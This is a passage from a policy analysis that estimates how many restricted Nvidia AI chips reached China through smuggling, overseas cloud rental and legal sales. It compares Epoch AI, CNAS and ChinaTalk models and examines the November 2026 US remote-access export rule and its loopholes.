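| 80% | 2,256,000 | 902,000 | 376,000 | 282,000 |

To estimate which cells in a table like this are likely, analysts use a Monte Carlo simulation. They first decide what values each uncertain input could take and how likely each value is. The detection rate, for example, might usually be near 25 percent but occasionally far higher. A computer then draws a random value for each input according to those likelihoods and calculates the total. One draw might combine a 60 percent arrival share with a 40 percent detection rate, which gives 423,000 H100e. The next might combine 45 percent with 15 percent, which gives 846,000. After many thousands of draws, the computer sorts the results. The middle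 one is the median, and the 90 percent range leaves out the lowest and highest 5 percent.

Epoch AI's diversion simulation has a median of about 530,000 H100e and a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million, close to the middle row of the table. The simulation calculates what the analysts' assumptions imply when all of them are uncertain at once. It adds no information about smuggling, and if the assumptions are wrong, the range will be wrong too.

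One questionable assumption is that the same detection rate applies to cases of every size. A scheme that buys billions of dollars' worth of servers is surely harder to hide than a student with six chips. If investigators and reporters had already found every giant scheme but only a quarter of the smaller ones, and half the chips arrived, the total would be about 186,000 H100e instead of 564,000. That scenario is extreme, because nobody can rule out a third giant scheme. But dividing the chip count from the two known giant schemes by 25 percent assumes that six more of the same size, or a great many smaller ones, remain undetected. Readers who find that implausible have reason to favour the lower half of the published range.

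### Where the detection rate comes from

Epoch AI uses a median detection rate of about 25 percent. The study's main text gives a 90 percent range of 10 to 80 percent, but a footnote gives 10 to 60 percent. The discrepancy affects only the low end of the smuggling estimates. In the middle row of the table, cutting the highest rate from 80 to 60 percent raises the lowest total from 176,000 to 235,000.

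The median draws on two other kinds of hidden crime, tax evasion and corporate fraud, for which the study gives detection rates of 25 and 33 percent. Epoch AI thinks these are closer to chip smuggling than drug smuggling is. It sensibly expects a fairly high detection rate because an investigator who catches a repeat offender can often trace earlier shipments too, whereas a customs officer who seizes a parcel stops only that parcel.

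Even so, the comparison is weak. Tax authorities receive returns from the people they are checking, and they can audit a random sample to learn how much evasion they normally miss. Nobody has audited a random sample of exported AI servers. Corporate fraud leaves shareholders with losses and a reason to find the culprit, whereas the buyer and seller of a smuggled server usually have no reason to report it, and the server is in a country where American investigators can do very little. These differences point to a lower detection rate. On the other hand, few companies can supply thousands of AI servers, and several large newspapers have spent years looking for smuggled ones, which makes detection more likely. A detection rate of 25 percent is a reasonable guess, but so is 15 or 45 percent.

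The detection rate also rises over time. Cases surface years after the shipments, so the share of 2025 smuggling that is public will be higher in 2028 than it was in April 2026. An analyst who adds new cases to the list should therefore raise the detection rate too. If the rate stays at 25 percent, each newly discovered chip adds four to the estimated total, even when the earlier estimate already counted it among the undetected chips.

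New information since April about the two largest cases could raise or lower the estimate. *美가 막은 엔비디아 AI칩, 어떻게 中으로 흘러갔나* (정, 2026), a Korean summary of a Financial Times investigation, reports that a Malaysian affiliate of Megaspeed imported $4.6 billion of goods in the year from December 2024. According to unnamed sources, a large part of the chips went on to China. If even half of Megaspeed's 136,000 known chips did, that would be 68,000, well above Epoch AI's highest estimate. But the December indictment suggests that the Megaspeed and Super Micro cases overlap. Epoch AI treated them as separate, so it may have counted some servers twice.

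### Counting sellers in China

The resale estimate is possible because Chinese law does not forbid the sale of chips that America restricts, so traders in China can advertise. *The NVIDIA AI GPU Black Market* (2025), an investigation by the hardware review outlet GamersNexus, which met middlemen and repairers in Asia, describes the trade in China as "just a market".

*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), estimates the number of smuggled chips by multiplying the number of sellers by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024, CNAS put the number of sellers at 38 to 150. The centre of that range comes from The Wall Street Journal, which found about 70 distributors advertising restricted Nvidia chips and verified 25 of them. CNAS assumed the true number could be half or double, since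 some sellers have no real stock, some run several shops, and some of the biggest may never advertise.

Sales per seller are much harder to estimate. CNAS assumed between 17 and 1,000 chips a month, or about 200 to 12,000 a year. Because the ranges for sellers and for sales per seller are so wide, a sensible midpoint for each is the square root of the product of its two ends. This gives 75 sellers and about 1,560 chips a year each, for a total of about 118,000 chips, not far below the published median of 140,000.

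The bottom of the sales range comes from news reports, which CNAS found averaged about 200 chips per seller a year. At that rate, 75 sellers would account for 15,000 chips a year, about a ninth of the median estimate. So most of the estimate comes from the judgement that reporters had missed much larger sales.

That judgement has some support. Reporters documented single orders of 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800 chips. In written testimony to a House committee, Gregory C. Allen cited mid-2024 interviews by The Information, a technology news site, with members of eight smuggling networks. Each network provided evidence of H100 deals worth more than $100 million. One documented order of 2,400 chips cost $120 million, or $50,000 a chip. At that price, the eight networks would have sold at least 16,000 H100s between them. An estimate of 15,000 smuggled chips a year is therefore probably too low, though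 this evidence falls far short of establishing a figure of 140,000.

CNAS also searched three Chinese websites and found 132 listings for restricted hardware, 57 for servers and 75 for individual cards. Among sellers who gave their stock, the average was about 1,200 chips for server listings and 400 for card listings. Applying those averages to all the listings gives just under 100,000 chips. This total covers chips on offer in one month, not sales over a year, so it is weaker independent support than it appears. Some listings were also probably fake, and several brokers can advertise the same chips.

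Epoch AI kept the range of 38 to 150 sellers for 2024 and widened it to 20 to 200 for 2025, when reporters published fewer counts. It raised its upper limit for sales per seller for April to July 2025 because one firm, Gate of the Era, reportedly sold almost $400 million of chips in those months. It also scaled up the results, assuming that about 82 percent of smuggled chips pass through such middlemen and the rest go directly to users.

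The width of the range depends on how much sellers' volumes are assumed to vary together. Epoch AI modeled a random shock common to the whole market plus separate variation for each seller. With only the separate variation, high and low sellers would cancel out and the range for the total would be far too narrow, while a single random draw shared by all sellers would make it far too wide. The resulting estimate has a median of about 700,000 H100e through 2025 and a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

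### Combining the two results

Epoch AI gave more weight to the diversion estimate because it rests on specific cases. The combined median of 660,000 is still closer to the resale estimate of 700,000 than to the diversion estimate of 530,000, because Epoch AI averaged random draws from the two simulations, and both simulations produce a few very large values.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose each of two estimates is equally likely to be 200, 500 or 1,600, so each has a median of 500. The nine possible pairs have averages of 200, 350, 350, 500, 900, 900, 1,050, 1,050 and 1,600. The median of these averages is 900, even though each estimate still has a median of 500. The extremes are also rarer, because an average of 1,600, for example, requires both estimates to be 1,600.

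That narrowing is justified only if the errors in the two estimates are independent. The estimates share some evidence, since several cases appear on both lists and the same newspapers supplied much of the material. The chips that the Financial Times saw for sale in mid-2025 may include servers from the Super Micro case. The combined range of 290,000 to 1.6 million is therefore probably too narrow, especially at the low end. A lower bound near 180,000, where the diversion range starts, would be easier to defend.

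Nvidia has dismissed smuggling as "a drop in the bucket", according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. That is defensible for 3 percent of the company's worldwide sales, but it understates the chips' importance to China, which has far less compute than the world as a whole.

### How three estimates compare

*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the newsletter ChinaTalk, gives another estimate for 2025 and uses the CNAS figure for 2024. Epoch AI dates it to April 2025, but it must have come out about a year later, because it draws on the Super Micro charges of March 2026. The table is based on Epoch AI's comparison and shows medians in thousands, with 90 percent ranges in brackets.

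| Period | Earlier estimate | Chips | H100e | Epoch AI: chips | Epoch AI: H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | CNAS | 136 (17–772) | 103 (13–599) | 169 (66–440) | 159 (64–419) |
| 2025 | ChinaTalk | 216 (123–388) | 312 (176–565) | 280 (110–751) | 480 (189–1,289) |
| Both years | CNAS and ChinaTalk | 378 (191–1,012) | 452 (194–1,300) | 466 (211–1,086) | 663 (294–1,593) |

The yearly medians don't add up exactly to the totals, which is normal for lopsided distributions. The 452,000 has a separate problem, because ChinaTalk counted each of the 140,000 chips from 2024 as one H100e, reasoning that smugglers would bother only with the best chips. The conversion in the table allows for older A100s, each worth about a third of an H100, and gives 103,000 H100e. Adding that to the 312,000 would make about 415,000.

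For 2024, the estimates in H100e differ mostly because they assume different mixes of chips. Epoch AI assumed that about 83 percent were H100s or H200s, while CNAS assumed about 67 percent. For 2025, Epoch AI's median is 54 percent higher than ChinaTalk's because it includes 30 percent more chips and each chip counts for 19 percent more H100e on average. Epoch AI assumed that about half of the 2025 chips were from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, whose B200 counts as roughly 2.5 H100e. The Super Micro indictment and the Financial Times reporting both support a large Blackwell share, so Epoch AI's mix looks better than ChinaTalk's.

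The three estimates share methods and sources, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The approach comes from *AI Chip Smuggling into China*, an earlier report by a think tank, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, which tried to estimate how many chips determined smugglers could move. CNAS developed it into the 2024 model, ChinaTalk started from that model's result, and Epoch AI used its seller counts and sales volumes. All three also drew on the same news investigations, and Epoch AI thanks the people behind the other two estimates for their feedback. If the assumed sales per seller are five times too high, all three estimates are too high.

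The estimates are also sensitive to the same surprises. The Super Micro charges alone raised ChinaTalk's median for 2025 by 30 percent, from 240,000 H100e to 312,000. CNAS had earlier considered that smugglers might set up real cloud companies as fronts. In its scenario, one to ten firms would each order 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and pass on 40 to 99 percent of them. At the top of those ranges, nearly a million chips a year would be smuggled, which helps explain why the CNAS estimate for 2024 goes as high as nearly 800,000. But CNAS gave only a 20 percent chance that smugglers were using this method on a large scale that year. If the allegations about Megaspeed are true, they were using it by 2025.

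### What black-market prices reveal

Prices provide a check that doesn't require counting smuggling cases. If smuggling chips into China were free and riskless, competition between smugglers would push the Chinese price down to the American one. The premium Chinese buyers pay is therefore a rough measure of how hard it is to smuggle in one more chip.

Smuggled chips were not very hard to buy in 2024, and even a doubling in price is modest for goods that a buyer is officially barred from having. CNAS found that smuggled chips cost little more than chips bought legally in the United States and arrived within weeks. Epoch AI found larger markups, with resale prices that could reach 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. Markups also varied a lot between deals. One broker sold $180 million of chips for $230 million, and another sold about $50 million of chips for $103 million.

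The H20 ban of April 2025 removed the best Nvidia chip that Chinese companies could buy legally. In July the Financial Times reported, in *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls*, that at least $1 billion of restricted chips had reached China in three months. Traders advertised them on Douyin and Xiaohongshu, two major Chinese social media platforms. One distributor compared the trade to a seafood market and said, "There's no shortage." The best-selling chip was the B200, which is far more powerful than the H20.

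Epoch AI converts the $1 billion into about 24,000 chips, or 44,000 H100e. Its median estimate for 2025 averages 70,000 chips a quarter, so if that median is right, the reporters found about a third of the chips smuggled in an average quarter. That share is plausible, but it is only a weak test of the median, because their report helped set the resale model's assumptions.

Washington lifted the ban in July 2025, and demand for smuggled chips seemed to fall. Beijing then restricted H20 imports, and it is unclear whether the black market recovered. By early 2026 prices were climbing, and in April a server with Nvidia's newer B300 chips cost about 7 million yuan ($1 million), nearly double its earlier price (The Standard, *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China*). By June it cost more than 8 million yuan, and the price of servers with five-year-old A100s had roughly tripled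 to as much as 600,000 yuan (Tom's Hardware, *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*). In November sellers in Shenzhen were asking up to $3.4 million for a B300 server, five to six times the American price (Ferreira, 2026, *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*).

A price reflects demand as well as supply, so these prices do not prove that smuggling has collapsed. In a hypothetical market where doubling the price makes smugglers deliver twice as many chips and buyers want half as many, a quadrupling of demand would double both the price and the flow of chips. A crackdown that cut the number of chips smugglers would deliver at any given price by three quarters would also double the price, but it would halve the flow. An observer who saw only the price could not tell which had happened, although the flow would be four times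 as large in the first case as in the second.

The crackdown and strong demand both seem to have raised prices in 2026. The traders behind the April report blamed the crackdown but also described strong demand from Chinese technology companies. The A100 prices suggest a general shortage, since many of those chips entered China legally before October 2022 and a border crackdown cannot remove them. A Chinese customs freeze on chips that the United States had approved made the shortage worse. Smuggling has probably fallen behind demand since 2025, but the prices do not prove that fewer chips are being smuggled.

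The November prices do show that the shortage is on China's side of the border. *US moves to 'close off indirect access' as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026) reports that in the same month, sellers elsewhere were offering thousands of B300s meant for data centres serving Chinese customers. The new rule on remote access had undermined that business. Such a wide price gap is good evidence that the controls are now making chips expensive to obtain, but it also creates a strong incentive to break them. A smuggler who pays $600,000 for a server and sells it for $3.4 million keeps 82 percent of the sale price before other expenses. At that margin, the maximum civil fine would deter smuggling only if the chance of paying it in full were above about 40 percent.

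The $3.4 million figure is the highest asking price, not the price of a completed sale. The 2026 prices also can't test estimates that stop at the end of 2025. The evidence from the period those estimates cover, with low premiums in 2024 and "no shortage" in mid-2025, is more consistent with a large flow than a small one, but it is about equally consistent with 300,000 and 900,000 H100e.

### What customs data can add

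Trade records are most reliable when exporters have no reason to lie. CNAS cites customs data showing that shipments of American chips from China to Russia rose from $51 million in 2021 to more than $570 million in 2022, despite American sanctions. The Chinese exporters could declare these goods because they weren't breaking Chinese law. By contrast, sellers of AI chips smuggled into China say some shipments are disguised as tea or toys.

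At $30,000 per chip, the $13.4 million of diverted shipments that C4ADS found would contain about 450 chips, roughly a thousandth of Epoch AI's median estimate. Trade records are more useful for identifying companies than for measuring smuggling. In an earlier investigation with The New York Times, C4ADS combined trade records with more than 100,000 procurement documents and found a Vietnamese firm that appeared to be importing servers marked as containing restricted chips.

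National totals are harder to use. CNAS points out that Singapore accounted for 18 percent of Nvidia's revenue in 2024, far more than its local AI industry seemed to need. That warrants scrutiny, but multinational customers can pay through a Singapore office for servers shipped directly to another country. Customs categories also group AI servers with ordinary computers, so a rise in server imports may have nothing to do with restricted chips.

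Customs data are much more informative when somebody can compare them with a count of installed chips. The suspected shortfall at Megaspeed emerged from comparing import records with Nvidia's catalogue of its customer's machines. A similar comparison for every large buyer in Southeast Asia would put an upper limit on diversion through the region without guessing a detection rate, but data centre operators would have to let somebody count their machines and see them running.

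## Measuring and limiting computing power rented abroad

Counting every machine in Southeast Asia's data centres would show whether chips had gone missing, but not who was using the rest. Chinese companies rent some of those machines, which was generally lawful until 19 November 2026. There is probably more rented compute than smuggled compute, and it leaves even fewer traces.

### Why renting was lawful

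American export rules apply to things that change hands or cross borders, such as chips, software and technical documents. In its 2009 and 2014 opinions, BIS did not count rented computing capacity as an export. It took the same view of hosted software. According to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, a company could let foreigners use a program on an American server as long as they could not download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

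In a typical arrangement, a Malaysian data-centre company bought the servers and rented them to a Chinese customer. The seller needed no licence because neither the country nor the buyer was restricted, and the export rules did not cover the rental contract. If the customer's own Malaysian subsidiary had bought the same servers for the same building, the seller would have needed a licence under the headquarters test, even if the same engineers had used them for the same work.

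For about a year, some sellers doubted whether even the subsidiary's purchase needed a licence. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) traces the confusion to the Diffusion Rule, which in January 2025 moved the headquarters test for the most powerful chips into a new worldwide licence requirement. Four months later BIS announced that it would not enforce the worldwide requirement, and exporters asked whether the older headquarters test still applied. BIS confirmed in May 2026 that it did, but also told "bona fide" data-centre operators that they could keep using and servicing the chips they already had until further notice. The guidance therefore did little about any chips that Chinese subsidiaries had bought in the meantime.

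Jensen Huang told senators on 3 December that there was "largely no difference" between using chips remotely and possessing them, and that remote access was "a feature of the last policy" (Rogelberg, 2026, *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips*). He has a point about the policy. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, a Carnegie Endowment analysis (Tan, 2026), notes that for years BIS could have attached conditions on remote use to its chip licences and chose not to. Huang is also right that training works equally well remotely. But a cloud provider can cut off a customer, and Tan notes that some military uses, such as autonomous weapons, still need the chips on site.

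### The known deals

INF Tech, a start-up in Shanghai, is one of the best-documented renters. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that the company was using about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre to train AI systems for finance and science. Tan considers this enough to adapt an advanced model but orders of magnitude too little to train a new one. That is true of the very largest training runs, but the gap is smaller for a run of 10^26 operations. Such a run would keep 32,000 H100s busy for three months. INF Tech's cluster has the computing power of between 5,000 and 6,000 H100s, so it would take about a year and a half.

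In December 2025 Tencent, one of China's largest technology companies, made a much bigger deal, agreeing to pay $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s through a Japanese cloud provider. That is $80,000 a chip, about what an American buyer pays per chip for a server with the newer B300s, so Tencent was probably reserving the hardware for years. The chips have about as much computing power as 35,000 H100s. If they are all in one place, Tencent could complete the same training run in about three months.

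Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, have trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centres. Tan also counts at least eleven state-linked Chinese entities that have sought restricted American technology through cloud services in third countries, though this does not show that they obtained it. Chinese customers have reserved much of Southeast Asia's new data-centre capacity under contracts of five to seven years.

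### Estimating the total without customs records

When a Malaysian company imports a server, customs officers can record the importer, the value and the country of origin. A Chinese customer may rent the server months later under a private contract, and no further goods cross a border. The server's users can also change from week to week, for example from a bank in Kuala Lumpur to a laboratory in Shenzhen.

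The US government had no ready figure either. In August 2026, BIS was still mapping how Chinese AI companies rented Nvidia chips, according to Stanciuc's *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (2026). When it announced its new rule in November, it did not quantify the computing power involved, as EconoTimes pointed out in *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026).

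Analysts therefore estimate rented computing power indirectly. Adding up the rentals reported in news articles, press releases and earnings calls gives a lower bound, and adding up all the cloud capacity that anyone could rent gives an upper bound. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, an analysis from May 2026, used both methods and got a range of 670,000 to 9 million H100e. The top of that range assumes that restricted users rent everything on the market, and the analysis's preferred figure is near the bottom. INF Tech and Tencent together account for only about 40,000 H100e, so nearly all of the 670,000 must come from other arrangements. Some of the 670,000 may be capacity that Chinese companies have reserved but do not yet use.

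ChinaTalk used a Monte Carlo simulation to estimate the computing power China rents abroad at about 1 million H100 equivalents (H100e), more than twice its estimate of the compute smuggled in 2024 and 2025. Renting that much would raise the compute available to China by at least 80 percent, which implies that China had no more than about 1.25 million H100e from all other sources.

A third figure comes from a December report by the Center for Technology and Statecraft, a research group, as described by Rogelberg. The group estimates that about 13 percent of China's remote access to American chips runs through data centres in the United States. ByteDance accounts for most of that share, and the group expects it to be renting the equivalent of about 60,000 top Blackwell chips there by the end of 2026. If ByteDance made up the whole 13 percent, China's worldwide total would be 60,000 ÷ 0.13,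 or about 460,000 such chips. At 2.5 H100e each, that is nearly 1.2 million H100e, and the true total would be higher because ByteDance is not the only renter. But the group's estimate for ByteDance ranges from 10,000 to 200,000 chips, so the worldwide figure could easily be several times too high or too low.

The three results are close enough to suggest that China rents around a million H100e, give or take a factor of two. The same published deals probably influenced all three, so they are not independent. They also refer to different months in a fast-growing market.

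Analysts can also estimate how much compute Chinese companies use from what they do with it. In a second ChinaTalk article, Nick Corvino estimated how much compute China needs to train its models and serve its users. China's official count of generative AI users was 602 million in December 2025, but that includes people who used an AI feature just once. Corvino thinks 175 to 240 million use AI regularly enough to matter. Training was the largest category of demand in his estimate, which makes this method less reliable because developers often keep their training compute secret.

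One could estimate how much computing power China rents abroad by subtracting the chips inside the country from this total, but the errors would be large. Suppose, with invented figures, that China's demand is 2.5 million H100e, that chips inside the country supply 1.5 million, and that each figure could be wrong by a fifth. The estimate would be 1 million, but the true figure could be anywhere from 200,000 to 1.8 million.

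Cloud providers have much better information because they bill the customers. ChinaTalk argues that the United States cannot know how China uses its compute unless providers have to identify their customers and report on them, as banks do. These "know your customer" reports would be the closest thing to a customs record for rented compute, although a customer with a good front company could still deceive the provider.

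### What the November 2026 rule requires

The new rule regulates the chips that providers need. It does not ban renting, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has not fully abandoned its opinions of 2009 and 2014. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips now needs a licence if they know that the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies caught by the headquarters test, such as Chinese companies and their foreign subsidiaries. This applies to data centres anywhere outside the United States. BIS will judge applications case by case, so it may approve some.

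Compute is significant above 12,000,000 "aggregate TPP", which is the sum of the TPP of all the chips involved. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800 and a B200 about 36,000:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

12,000,000 ÷ 36,000 ≈ 330 B200s

If INF Tech's 2,300 Blackwells each have the TPP of a B200, its cluster has a total TPP of about 83 million, roughly seven times the threshold. Tencent's total is 540 million, or 45 times the threshold. A cluster just under the limit would take more than ten years to complete a run of 10^26 operations, but it could fine-tune models or serve many users.

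The calculation includes the chips in "linked data centres", which are sites that share resources, balance work between them and replicate data as a unified whole. An operator therefore can't stay below the limit by putting 400 H100s in each of two connected buildings. Whose use counts towards the limit is less clear, because BIS's explanation of the rule refers to compute for "an entity" in one passage and for "companies" in another. If each customer has its own limit, ten Chinese tenants could each rent 700 H100s in the same building. If the limit applies to all of them together, they could rent only about 760 in total. Morrison Foerster advises companies to comment on the counting method before the comment period closes on 19 January 2027.

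As elsewhere in the export rules, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability. Chip sellers and data centres have to investigate their customers, including any indirect Chinese ownership or control. The rule also covers compute supplied indirectly, so a licence is still needed if a Japanese cloud company rents servers in Thailand and resells the time to a Chinese company. It also covers foreign-made machines that contain just a few American chips. Export rules often exempt foreign products with a small share of American content, but this control has no such exemption.

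A separate part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever will use them. Companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt if the required reports are filed. These reports are monthly, according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). The exemption covers only the licence for the destination, so an American cloud company in Thailand still needs a licence if it plans to rent large amounts of compute to Chinese customers.

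| Owner and location of the data centre | Rented to one Chinese company | Licence for new chips |
|---|---|---|
| Thai company in Thailand | Nothing | Yes, because of the destination |
| Thai company in Thailand | 800 H100s | Yes, because of both destination and use |
| American company in Thailand | 700 H100s | No, but reports are due |
| American company in Thailand | 800 H100s | Yes, because of the use |
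| Japanese company in Japan | 700 H100s | No |
| Japanese company in Japan | 800 H100s | Yes, because of the use |
| Any company in the United States | Any number | No |

Chips already abroad are harder to regulate because nobody has to ship them. BIS therefore treats some changes of use as transfers. If a Malaysian operator bought chips for local customers and now wants to rent 800 H100s to a company in Shenzhen, it needs a licence even though the chips stay where they are, and even if it took no part in the original export.

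Data centres that provided significant compute to Chinese companies before the rule have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". Sellers have until 21 December to complete shipments that were already on their way on 19 November, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a short summary of work by the research firm SemiAnalysis.

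The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that a shop or social network shows each user. BIS considers them less of a security threat than advanced AI models.

### Ways around the rule

A Chinese company could rent 750 H100s from each of several unconnected providers and stay under the limit everywhere. This would work for serving users, but it would work badly for training a large model, and connecting the sites to fix that might make them count as linked data centres. Splitting also becomes unwieldy at the scale of the present market. Tencent would need 46 sites to replace its 15,000 B200s, and renting a million H100e this way would take more than 1,300 sites. The loophole will therefore be more useful to small laboratories than to Tencent or ByteDance.

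A parent company can rent unlimited computing power if nobody recognises it. Tan warns that shell companies can conceal who owns a customer and that private networks can disguise where its users are. C4ADS struggled to identify Megaspeed's owners, which shows how hard the headquarters test can be to apply. A provider earns money from every customer it accepts, so it has a reason to stop investigating once the paperwork looks adequate. The legal definition of knowledge is meant to discourage that, but prosecutors would have to prove what the provider suspected. A start-up with Chinese founders that really moves its headquarters to Singapore would not need to hide anything, because the founders' nationality is not part of the test.

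The recommender exception may be the easiest to abuse. ByteDance and Alibaba run some of the world's largest recommender systems and also develop advanced language models, and both kinds of work can run on the same chips. Cloud providers generally say they do not monitor what customers run, partly for privacy, although Tan notes that they have the technical ability to do so. A provider that wants to rely on the exception would need to monitor what the customer runs or trust the customer's own account of it.

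Data centres with existing Chinese tenants may have a good reason to ignore the February deadline. The threatened penalty is the loss of future chips, which would ruin an operator that plans to expand every year but would hardly affect one with a full building and a five-year contract. BIS might try to punish such an operator in other ways, but the operator could argue in court that it had transferred nothing.

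The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) will also have trouble finding violations. Tenants' names are in contracts, invoices and network logs, so an inspector can't identify them by counting servers and checking that they are running. BIS had few officers in the region even for checking physical chips. BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule, which is unusual. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." In practice, providers will do most of the checking.

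Supporters can reply that a rule need not catch every tenant if large companies are afraid to break it. Operators need new chips, loans and insurance, and suppliers of all three can cut them off long before any inspection. BIS has also threatened governments that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter chip controls. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) as a sign that America is "serious about closing dangerous export control loopholes".

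The rule's first few weeks support that argument. AIAIAI.FYI reports that Nvidia told partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, that banks paused related loans, and that SemiAnalysis had identified $12.58 billion of delayed or cancelled AI cloud business. At the price Tencent paid, that sum would rent about 157,000 B200s, with more than half the computing power of the 670,000 H100e in the lower estimate of China's rentals. The comparison is rough, since some of the business may have involved other customers and a delayed deal can still go ahead with a licence. SemiAnalysis, one of the firms that follows the market most closely, still expects Chinese cloud companies to double their leasing of overseas data centres between 2026 and 2029, according to Rogelberg.

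### Objections from industry and from Beijing

Critics in the industry complain about the same disruption. A Malaysian data centre with no Chinese customers now needs a licence for its next chips, and its lenders may not wait to learn whether it gets one. SemiAnalysis supports some restrictions, but a few days before the rule it warned that badly designed ones damage American interests (Patel, Doug and colleagues, 2026, *Nvidia and the World Without Jensen*). By 4 December, the firm observed that suppliers and investors were "putting the brakes on anything related to China" (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026, *No Red Flags*).

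Checking customers also costs money, and a foreign operator might prefer Chinese chips that come without American paperwork. Tan considers this a serious long-term risk because Southeast Asia's market for data-centre space is growing faster than the rest of the world's. The objection is weak for now because Chinese suppliers have a severe shortage of AI chips to export, so an operator that gives up Nvidia has few alternatives.

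A better argument concerns timing. Six months before the rule, Tan compared cloud controls to a lever that Washington could pull only once. While Chinese companies depended on rented American chips, the United States could threaten to cut them off in a crisis. Once it did so, it would lose that threat and give Beijing another reason to build its own chips. But the threat alone does not slow Chinese AI, and Chinese developers were meanwhile training better models.

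Banning Chinese developers from renting American computing power may also deprive American intelligence agencies of information. Under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, the government can obtain information from American cloud providers about foreigners abroad. A Chinese developer that rents from one of these providers may therefore reveal much more about its work than one that trains at home on smuggled chips. How much the agencies have learned this way is not public, so outsiders can't tell whether this is a strong reason to keep renting legal.

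EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026) reported that China's Commerce Ministry warned on 17 November that it would take countermeasures if the United States acted unilaterally. Beijing has carried out such threats before. In 2025 the United States extended some export controls to majority-owned subsidiaries of restricted Chinese companies. China responded, partly because of American tariffs, with sweeping restrictions on rare-earth exports, and the two governments then suspended their measures for a year. China makes 93 percent of the world's magnets, which the American defence industry needs. It can therefore harm the United States in ways unrelated to AI, and the United States may grant more licences or enforce the rule less strictly to avoid that.

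### American data centres and the Remote Access Security Act

Chinese companies can still rent any number of chips inside the United States. A sale from Nvidia to a data centre in Texas is not an export, so BIS has no licence to attach conditions to. Tan points out that this holds even when the buyer is the American subsidiary of a foreign company. A Chinese company may therefore be able to own chips in Texas that it would need a licence to buy in Singapore.

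The 60,000 chips that ByteDance is thought to be renting in the United States would have a combined TPP about 180 times the rule's threshold if each matched a B200. Some may be serving TikTok's American business, of which ByteDance still owns 19.9 percent, rather than training Chinese models. The number of chips is also uncertain. SemiAnalysis expects Chinese spending on computing in American data centres to reach tens of billions of dollars by the end of 2026. At $600,000 for an eight-chip server, 60,000 chips would cost $4.5 billion and 200,000 would cost $15 billion. Either the number of chips is near or above the top of the estimated range, or much of the spending is on other things, such as buildings, power and future years of rent.

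Tan predicted in May that a rule covering only foreign data centres would encourage Chinese companies to move to American ones. Their main reason to stay away has been the fear that American agencies would watch them. Now that the foreign route is restricted, more of them may accept that risk. The compute would train Chinese models just as well in America, but some in Washington might welcome the move because the government can observe and cut off a customer in Texas more easily than one in Malaysia.

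The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS power over both routes. It would change the legal definition of an export to include remote access to controlled technology, so BIS could regulate the rental itself without relying on a shipment or a change of use. This would also weaken the argument that a data centre transfers nothing if it moves no chips. Cloud providers would have to verify that their customers were either unrestricted or licensed, and BIS could seek civil and criminal penalties against providers at home and abroad.

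The Act would not restrict any rentals by itself, because BIS would still have to write the regulations. It would have to decide which foreigners to cover, how much compute to allow them, and how to distinguish AI training from video streaming or office software. Tan suggests starting with strict identity checks on companies on American blacklists, and auditing other customers once they rent more than a set amount. These checks would provide much of the information about customers that current estimates lack.

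The House passed the bill 369 to 22. An earlier version passed the House in 2024 as part of a larger package but stalled in the Senate. In November Patel and colleagues thought it likely that this bill or a similar one would move forward, and on 4 December Nanos and colleagues still listed it among upcoming legislation. If the Senate does not pass it before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, the bill will lapse and have to go through the House again.

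## Counting the chips sold to China legally

Chinese companies have also legally bought well over a million American AI chips with Washington's knowledge. Some of the chips fell just below the limits, and others were sold under licence. Any judgement of the controls should include these sales, which are P in the leakage share. Leaving them out would overstate the gap that smugglers had to fill and understate the leakage share.

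### Chips built to fit the limits

Nvidia designed chips to comply with each set of thresholds. The A800 and H800 were an A100 and an H100 with slower links to other chips, which kept them outside the October 2022 rule. The October 2023 rule capped arithmetic speed but not link speed or memory, so for the H20 Nvidia cut the H100's arithmetic speed by 85 percent, kept the links at full speed and fitted faster memory.

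| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | Link speed (gigabytes per second) | Lawful sale to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 2.0 | 600 | Until October 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 2.0 | 400 | Until late 2023 |
| H100 | 15,800 | 3.35 | 900 | No |
| H800 | 15,800 | 3.35 | 400 | Until late 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 4.0 | 900 | Without a licence until April 2025 |
| H200 | 15,800 | 4.8 | 900 | With a licence, from 2026 |

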